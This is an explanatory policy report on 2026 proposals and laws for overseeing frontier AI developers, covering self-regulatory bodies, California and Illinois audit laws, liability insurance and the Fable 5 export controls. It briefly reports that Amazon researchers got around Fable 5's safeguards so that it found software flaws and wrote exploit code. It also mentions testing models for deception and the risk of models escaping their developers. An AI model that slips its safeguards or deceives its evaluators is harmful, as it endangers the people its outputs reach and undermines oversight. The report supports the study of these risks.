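On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He expects AI to match every cognitive ability of the brain within a few years. Under his plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

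Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the body's funding. He wants independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, to hold a majority on its board. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He hoped it would be working before the end of the year.

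Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator under the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's idea. So did David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told *Fortune* that he understood the pragmatic case for making the system voluntary at first, but wanted independent audits of the companies and a precise timetable for making the system compulsory.

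### Thomas's design

Thomas works out most of the details that the other proposals leave open. His body borrows from both FINRA and NERC.

| | FINRA | NERC | Thomas's AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Firms that trade securities for the public | Owners, operators and users of the main power grid | Developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Trustees independent of the industry | Two or three more independent than industry governors |
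| Supervisor's power over rules | Approve, reject or rewrite | Approve, send back or order a proposal | Approve or send back, order a proposal by a deadline, or impose its own |
| Money | Members' fees | Charges that electricity customers ultimately pay | A levy on providers of computing power |

The government supervisor, not the industry body, would control the membership threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test. It could also designate a company for membership if the company had arranged its work to stay under the limit. Thomas gives the supervisor this power because the threshold determines who pays and who votes, and existing members would gain from setting it to suit themselves.

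Developers would elect the industry governors together, so no company would own a seat. An independent candidate would need the support of majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the result. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects. But with five industry governors, any three could block a candidate they expected to be strict, so the independent majority might consist of people the developers were comfortable with.

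Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas considers this the main protection against political interference, now that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. This protection is in some tension with the nondelegation doctrine, under which courts accept private regulators because they are subordinate to the government. The PCAOB's private status did not stop the SEC from replacing its members. A court might treat an AI body the same way if Congress created it and named its first directors, as Thomas suggests Congress might.

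Thomas combines the SEC's power to rewrite rules with FERC's power to order an industry body to propose them. The supervisor could ask for a rule on the theft of model weights, for example, and set a deadline. If the proposed rule was inadequate, the supervisor could impose its own. Developers would usually prefer to write the rule themselves, so this threat should keep them working on it. To stop a political appointee from taking over the drafting, the statute would limit the subjects the supervisor could address, require reasons and public comment, and let courts settle disputes. NERC's record suggests that the deadlines would matter a lot.

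Thomas thinks the SEC would be a poor supervisor. It knows self-regulatory bodies well but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests for cyber and biological threats. He would build the supervisor from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models. CAISI would need more stability than it had in 2026. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic, as Kahn recounts.

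The levy on computing power would pay for staff. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. A levy of 0.1 per cent on $100 billion of computing would raise $100 million, enough for 60 engineers at that rate, with $40 million left for testing and other costs. Cloud companies would pass the levy on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold the money. This would work less well where one company is both provider and developer, as Google is. The law would have to count the computing Google uses for its own models, or developers without data centres would pay more than their share.

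Creating all this would require a statute. Thomas proposes starting sooner with a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. CAISI could approve the group's testing guidelines, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that followed them.

### A disputed release, step by step

In an example with invented figures, a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the body's rules apply to it. The supervisor has approved a rule requiring any model able to help with biological weapons to refuse at least 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a standard test. The developer's safety officer counts 985 refusals, signs the report and submits the model 30 days before the planned release, as Hassabis proposes.

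The body's examiners, who work separately from its test designers, reword the requests and count only 960 refusals. The developer replies that 25 of the 40 answers contained nothing that isn't in an ordinary textbook. If the developer is right, the model passes with 985.

Thomas wants most disputes to end at this point in a settlement. The developer might add a filter and retake the test, or accept closer monitoring after release. If it refuses to settle, the body holds a formal hearing. The developer can then appeal to the board, the supervisor and a federal court. The supervisor's experts could read the 25 answers themselves. A court would probably ask whether the supervisor had good reasons for its decision, and would be unlikely to regrade the answers.

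Meanwhile the developer can't release the model or use it internally, because it has not passed. If each of the three appeals took two months, a competitor could release something better before the case ended. A developer would therefore often add the filter even if it was right about the textbook answers. That may be tolerable where the danger is a biological weapon, but it gives the examiners a lot of unreviewed power. A statute could reduce that power by requiring the supervisor to decide within, say, two weeks. The Alpine ruling makes early review advisable anyway, since the developer could argue that a long block on its main product did as much damage as an expulsion.

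If the model passes and users later find a way around its filter, the industry body could order more tests or stricter monitoring. Thomas leaves major violations and the most drastic decisions to the government supervisor, which could suspend a released model or impose a large fine.

### Separating the test from the people who pay for it

Nguyen and colleagues agree that a body like FINRA could be reasonable, but they would divide its work. One group, funded without money from AI companies, would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Separate public-interest institutions would then carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with a civil-rights group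 such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

Their main worry is that developers would pay for their own examination. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave many of those securities top ratings that proved badly wrong. A majority of public governors would only partly solve this, because the governors may acquire conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen and colleagues would also tie each developer's funding to a promise of several years' access, including to unreleased models, so that the developer could not quietly withdraw either.

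Thomas's separation of test designers from examiners is a partial solution, but both groups would answer to the same board and be funded by the same levy. Thomas also wants developers' employees on the committees that draft rules, because they know the technology best and can work quickly. Nguyen and colleagues would welcome these employees' help with the testing tools but would not let companies fund the work of defining safety.

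Company accounting offers a possible compromise. FASB receives much of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so a company can't refuse to pay because it dislikes a rule. Writing specifications should also cost far less than testing models, so Congress could probably fund the writing directly. Staffing would be harder, because three organisations would need specialists instead of one.

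Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet certify a model as safe. They would have the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead, and state openly that its early results are provisional. Hassabis's proposal that models pass a test before release would require more confidence in the tests than this approach does.

### Capture, competitors, secrets and foreign models

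FINRA's record supports critics who expect an AI body to be lenient. Thomas replies that the supervisor could punish the body for failing to enforce its rules, or enforce them itself. He also expects developers to want their rivals examined, since a rule usually costs one company more than another. That is plausible when a rule affects companies differently, but less so when all of them find it expensive. A handful of developers could also agree to leave such a rule unenforced far more easily than 3,000 brokers could, and the supervisor would need its own testers to detect the lack of enforcement.

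Smaller companies fear the opposite, that the body will be strict with them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a protective "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

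This fear has precedent. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote at its annual meeting against allowing a plastic competitor. They won by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court later refused to protect them from antitrust law. To prevent this kind of capture, Thomas would give new developers a vote, limit any one company's influence and let the supervisor set the threshold. He adds that taking part costs little compared with training a frontier model. An industry-wide slowdown would need particularly close government supervision, because antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to delay their products.

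The examining body would also have to protect secrets. An examiner might discover that a model can break into a class of military computers, and foreign spies would have good reason to target a body with early access to all the leading models. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing ratings, giving detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classifying the most dangerous details. A small group with security clearances would use intelligence to improve the tests without letting the government write them. Outsiders would still have to trust the ratings without seeing the evidence, which is a good reason to have a second cleared team repeat some of the tests.

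Foreign models would be the hardest to cover. Thomas would forbid American cloud companies and resellers to offer a closed foreign model until the industry body had certified it. The developer of a model with published weights has little reason to cooperate, so the company deploying it in the United States would be responsible. The supervisor would keep a register of approved models, and the deployer would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Thomas concedes that determined individuals would get around this, but thinks business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. Kahn points out that no rule about the American market would apply to a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

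Foreign companies would have to comply without getting a vote. Thomas defends this as normal, since foreign companies list on American stock exchanges under rules they did not write. Nguyen and colleagues worry that the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan would not accept an American industry body as an authority. Their proposal reserves board seats for allied governments. The two positions are compatible, because an allied official could sit on the board without any foreign company getting a vote. For the longer run, Google proposes that countries test their own developers' models and recognise each other's approvals.

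### An authority without a supervisor

By September the federal plan had stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed it publicly, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news outlet The Information.

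OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should keep their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also run tests. Some thought CAISI had too few resources, while others were unsure how to divide the work with it. They were considering Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and others for senior positions, but had not yet approached everyone on their list. 李 adds that they did not expect the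 first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-model developers.

An authority of this kind would lack the compulsory membership and supervising government agency that make FINRA's rules binding. A developer that disliked a finding could leave. The authority would be more like NERC before 2003, whose members could ignore its rules until Congress acted after a disaster. It could still write common definitions of an incident or a competent auditor, which would help any later regulator. But competitors who used it to agree on release dates would have no supervising agency to protect them from antitrust law.

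The proposed body had no confirmed launch by early December 2026, though The Information had reported hopes of a start by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is separate from the White House accord of 29 September, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI. That accord commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and regular meetings to develop standards, but it has no legal force and names no agency to supervise them, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

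CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the signatories agreed with the White House to hire their external auditors by the end of the month. Unless the new authority opens very quickly, the signatories will choose their auditors before it has certified any.

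## California and Illinois: private organisations that verify AI developers

In September 2026 California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI developers. It will designate some private assessors as independent verification organisations, or IVOs, but no developer has to hire one. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California's scheme developed from a more ambitious proposal, in which private organisations would do most of the regulating.

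### A market for regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark want governments to license competing private regulators and require companies to buy their services. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. They first published the idea in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2.

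The argument for regulatory markets is that governments are too slow to turn broad goals into technical requirements for AI. Companies and standards bodies can do it faster, but they end up making political choices that belong to elected governments. Under regulatory markets, the government would choose the result it wants, and private regulators would work out how to achieve it.

For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator would get a licence by showing that its methods could keep its clients below that rate. Every car company would have to sign up with a licensed regulator, pay its fees and follow its requirements, but could switch regulators. One regulator might write ordinary rules, while another might use machine learning to spot risky driving in the cars' data. The government would track accidents among each regulator's clients and could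 suspend the licence of a regulator with poor results.

Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI is harder because nobody can count the biological attacks that a model has made possible and set a target rate for them. A government expert group would judge whether a testing company's work justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make a biological weapon. The group would also define "high confidence" and revise the definition over time, so experts rather than elected officials would largely decide how much risk is acceptable.

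Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark answer that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because each would have to achieve the result the government sets to keep its licence. Regulators would also have a reason to expose competitors who cheated. This works only if the government is willing to revoke licences and has the staff to know when it should. As warnings, Hadfield and Clark cite the FAA's weak supervision of Boeing and the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

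Hadfield and Clark argue that supervising five or ten private regulators would be easier than supervising 1,000 companies. This advantage mostly disappears for frontier AI because there are so few developers. They also concede that a field with only two or three companies could hardly support several competing regulators.

*Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulatory market mathematically and recommends that the government pay private regulators by default, then withhold the money if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Paying a bounty for each violation found can leave regulators with little reason to improve their methods, because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how closely regulators are looking.

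### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme that gives participating developers legal protection. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that later turned his plan into model legislation.

A government commission would license several private bodies. Each would write its own safety and security standards and audit its client developers once a year. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits over injury or damage) when a user misused its model to harm someone. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so OpenAI could not have relied on it after the Hugging Face breach.

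Ball argues that we don't hold a phone company liable when a customer commits fraud by phone, and that AI will have at least as many uses as the phone network. Without protection from liability, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first real safety standards through individual lawsuits. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can train its model to refuse a dangerous request, while a phone company has no practical way to refuse a fraudulent call.

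Ball addresses the leniency problem by making a lax regulator risky for all its clients. Suppose developers A and B both choose the same lax body, and B's poorly checked model causes a disaster. If the commission revokes the body's licence, A loses its legal protection too. A therefore has a reason to avoid that body, however convenient its audits are.

Ball calls this a blunt instrument. It would work best with several private bodies of similar size. If one body certified most of the industry, the commission would hesitate to remove most developers' protection at once, just as accounting regulators can hardly risk closing one of the Big Four.

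### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Legislators then replaced its contents with a scheme much like Ball's, which Fathom backed. The successive drafts, which the news organisation CalMatters tracks in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), show how much changed afterwards:

| Version | Who approves the private assessors | What an assessment is worth in court |
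|---|---|---|
| First AI version | The state attorney general | Certification is a defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| Second | The attorney general, who also writes rules on conflicts of interest | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proves otherwise |
| Later drafts | A new AI Standards and Safety Commission | The presumption is gone |
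| Law as enacted | The Government Operations Agency, an existing department | An audit is relevant but does not settle the case |

The final law also omits the powers and requirements that the early drafts set out for assessors. Under those drafts, assessors would have certified individual models and withdrawn certification from any that stopped meeting their requirements. Each assessor would have needed a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" and covered specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape from their developers.

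Dropping the commission also left California without a new dedicated body in which specialists might have built up experience. The shield, which was also dropped, was the most controversial provision in the bill but also the main reason for a developer to take part.

### The two laws California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, written by Sen. Jerry McNerney, and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

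SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods, has enough technical experts, and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must have a procedure for suspending an IVO, for example over misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes to its governance or funding.

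A developer can pay an IVO "reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. The rule prevents the developer from paying a bonus for a favourable report, but not from switching to another IVO the following year.

California has also left out the part of Hadfield and Clark's original scheme that was supposed to make it democratic, in which the government sets the result that companies must achieve. SB 813 instead lets applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency mostly judges whether the applicants are competent and independent. This leaves the assessor and the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

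Under the provision on lawsuits, if someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. An audit could presumably also count against a developer that received a bad report and did nothing. The provision's wording doesn't require the auditor to be a designated IVO, so an audit by someone else under the right standard might also qualify.

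AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors but not for developers. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures what a model can do might therefore not have to register.

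Mondaq lists the main rules for registered auditors:

- They cannot take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would be likely to impair their objectivity.
- They cannot evaluate their own earlier work.
- They cannot assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months.
- Their report must describe the results, the remedies for any deficiencies, whether the client followed its own safety standards, and the limits of the audit.
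- They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

An auditor also can't look for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them start as soon as the audit is over. That weakens the rule, because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be agreeable even if they never discuss a job. But a long ban might have discouraged the few people who can do this work.

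Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because they already answer to the state's accountancy board, which would investigate complaints about them. The agency expected a 2025 version of the bill to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

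### Newsom's executive order

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. It must also open the registry of auditors during 2027, although Mondaq gives the deadline as 1 May in one place and 1 December in another. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

The order also asked the agency to work with national experts on stronger measures and to send recommendations to the governor's office by 16 November 2026. The experts were to consider whether IVOs could work on site at frontier developers and check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. They were also to consider a "kill switch" verified by the government, and whether developers should have to report losing control of a model. A governor can direct a state agency but generally can't create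 new duties for private companies, so most of these measures would probably need another law.

### One developer in both states

Suppose it is 2029 and a developer is large enough to be covered by both states' rules. California's 2025 transparency law already requires it to publish a safety framework. The developer promises in its framework that no more than 50 employees can copy its model weights. The names and figures in this example are invented.

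If California's laws were the only ones that applied, the developer could skip the audit. It hires an IVO anyway, for a fixed fee of $1 million. The auditors find that 80 employees can copy the weights, and their report to the developer has to include this problem and a remedy. The IVO's annual report to the state covers its methods and funding, but does not have to include what it found at a particular client. The IVO also can't make the developer fix the problem or delay a release.

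A few months later an employee steals the weights and uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. If the developer had cut access to 50 people soon after the audit, it could use the audit as evidence that it was careful. The hospital's lawyers would want to show the jury the audit if the developer had ignored it. Under the first AI version of SB 813, certification could have given the developer a complete defence.

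Illinois makes audits mandatory. One audit might serve in both states, because under SB 813 the California agency must accept work done for substantially similar requirements where practical. According to Mondaq, this isn't automatic, and somebody would have to compare the two states' requirements. The states could also agree to recognise the same assessors. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar arrangement for countries, in which each country would license only the private regulators it trusts and a company would choose a regulator licensed everywhere it wants to do business.

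Requiring an annual audit ensures that someone checks each developer every year, but a developer may release several models between audits. The requirement could also lead to a shortage of auditors, like the one Europe had with medical device certifiers. California's criteria should be ready by May 2027, so Illinois developers would have a few months to use them as a guide before 2028.

Other states are trying intermediate versions. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs. Certification by one of them would help a developer in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. Congress could still override much of this, depending on what happens to the federal bills.

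### Who could do the work now

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes a varied market for AI evaluation. Some firms measure models against benchmarks or attack them to find weaknesses. Others bring in doctors or hiring managers to judge whether a system works in their field, and still others sell software that companies use to run their own tests. Only some of these firms could assess a frontier developer.

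The best-known specialist organisations are small. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research tests models for deception. Hadfield and Clark also mention Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that Anthropic hired in 2023 to study whether its models could help people make biological weapons. Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024. Many of the people who do this work know the developers well because they used to work for them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI.

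Consultancies charge the developer, whereas METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Hadfield and Clark expect that licensing would lead non-profits like METR either to raise much larger donations or to become companies with outside investors. A licensed market would provide more evaluators, but more of them would depend on developers' fees.

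An evaluator's access usually depends on what the developer will agree to. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR see the model's step-by-step reasoning and answered questions about its training. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's account before it was published. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account, but an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish can't promise to report everything it finds.

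In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These evaluators could see what happens during training and internal use, which a test just before release would miss. The review of OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research shows the value of such access.

The terms on which a developer admits evaluators matter more than its promise to admit them. A developer that chooses its evaluators and controls what they publish can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Evaluators who stay at one company for a long time may also come to see problems the way the company does. California could address some of these problems by choosing the evaluators itself, rotating them between companies and letting them report directly to the agency. The executive order asked only whether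 placing IVOs inside companies was feasible and would work.

Developers that signed the White House accord are due to choose their auditors before California publishes its criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), so they may settle some of the terms before the state does.

### Hiring your own referee

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), thinks the model is fundamentally flawed because developers usually choose and pay the organisations that assess them. An IVO that wants repeat business therefore has a reason to be lenient. Competition makes this worse, because a developer can look for the least strict IVO.

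Weil criticised SB 813 in July 2026, when he believed it had failed, partly because of the liability shield in an earlier version. He argued that a shield encourages a developer to do only what earns the certificate, even if it knows of other cheap ways to reduce risk. The final law avoids that problem, but developers can still choose and pay their assessors.

He also doubts that licensing can keep assessors honest, because a government that could reliably spot a lenient assessment would need experts as good as the assessors, and could then do much of the assessing itself. This overstates the problem a little, since an agency can check a few assessments in depth with far fewer experts than it would need to do every assessment itself. But it would still need some, and SB 813 doesn't provide for any.

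One solution is for the state to assign assessors and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial. Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the checking. Insurers would have a reason to judge the danger accurately, because they would have to pay the claims if they underestimated it and would lose customers to competitors if they overestimated it. They could hire the same experts as an IVO, charge developers less if they had better security, and refuse to continue a developer's cover until it fixed a problem. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure that insurers could pay claims.

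Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment was likely to cause fires. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it could hurt. Frontier AI is different, since a model might attack a company that has never used it. Car insurers are a closer comparison because they have to pay when their customers injure others, and they fund an institute that rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

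LawAI gives another reason why insurers might invest in safety when their customers do not. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, which benefits an insurer that covers the whole street but not the owner of the house.

### What insurance would leave uncovered

Insurance can encourage developers to improve security, but it gives them the weakest incentive to prevent the worst disasters. In a hypothetical case, a developer must carry $2 billion of cover, and its model has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a cyberattack that costs $1 billion. The insurer therefore expects to pay $20 million a year. If better security would halve the chance of an attack, the insurer would save $10 million a year and could offer a lower premium to a developer that adopts it.

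A catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year would add $100 million a year to society's expected costs, five times as much as the cyberattack. But the insurer would never pay more than $2 billion, so its own expected cost from the catastrophe would be only $200,000 a year. The premium would hardly change, and the insurer would have little reason to look for the danger.

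Weil admits that, for extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. He also argues that precautions against ordinary harm, such as protecting model weights and monitoring AI agents, reduce the chance of catastrophe too. That is true of those precautions, but less true of testing whether a model would help with biological weapons, which might never prevent an ordinary claim.

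He also suggests making all frontier developers pay a share when one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must after a serious reactor accident. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give each company a reason to watch the others and share safety research. Companies might also set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done. But careful companies would help pay for damage caused by careless ones, and even the whole industry could not cover a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

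Insurers also have little experience to base their prices on. Weil replies that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of accidents, that some already cover certain AI failures, and that they would charge more when they were unsure. But many insurers seem to prefer not to offer cover at all. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of clauses that exclude AI from policies, and recommends a national database of incidents to help insurers set prices.

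If insurance were compulsory, a developer that nobody would insure would have to stop. Weil accepts that a high premium may force a developer to slow down, and regards this as the system working. But a refusal might only mean that the insurer lacked data. Ball points out that in the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits left American makers of vaccines, aircraft and other products unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. A government backstop for the largest losses, which CSIS recommends, would make insurers more willing to take part, but it would also reduce how much they could lose.

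Annual policies that cover the company rather than a particular model would reduce the problem of frequent model changes. A large new training run or a decision to publish weights would lead the insurer to reassess the risk and the price. Insurers would still need somebody to test the new model. CSIS also wants governments to license IVOs. Weil's plan would change whom the evaluators answer to, but insurers would compete for the same small group of people.

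## The United States, Australia and Britain in 2026: who may stop a release

In June 2026 the US government kept two leading AI models off the open market, although no US law requires a model to be approved before release. Officials applied an export rule to Anthropic's Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, and neither led to a published standard that later developers could follow.

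### An order that denied creating a licence

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. Two months earlier, Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software and works out how to exploit them. Under an earlier draft of the order, the government would have asked developers for access to such models up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

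The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), shortened this to 30 days and made it voluntary. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests for cyber abilities and a framework for working with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, so the government may have it for more than 30 days before the public release.

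The NSA shares the design work with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. The other agencies only have to consult Commerce, through the head of the standards institute that houses CAISI.

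This arrangement gives the main technical judgment to people who know about cyberattacks, but outsiders cannot read the tests. It also covers only cyber abilities, so an ability to help with a biological weapon would not make a model count as covered.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because officials keep any powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

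### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from seeking. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

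The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said its response had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

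On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that a narrow way around the safeguards should not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

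Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the code that exploited one of them. If these results are right, the controls kept foreigners from an ability they could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while defending its own product, and the government has not published its own analysis.

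The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies three new steps:

- Commerce appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, where earlier rules had dealt with weights or source code.
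- It treated remote access as an export, although its own published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that using software over the internet generally was not one.
- It required a licence for every foreign person in the world, while the intelligence rule concerns particular countries such as China and Russia.

A bill already before Congress would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that authority. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside.

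Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A week after the letter, the government had given no official public explanation, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

### How the controls ended

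On 26 June a second letter let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refused harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

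Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. He wrote that "a license is no longer required" in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In his letter to the company, he credited its agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*.

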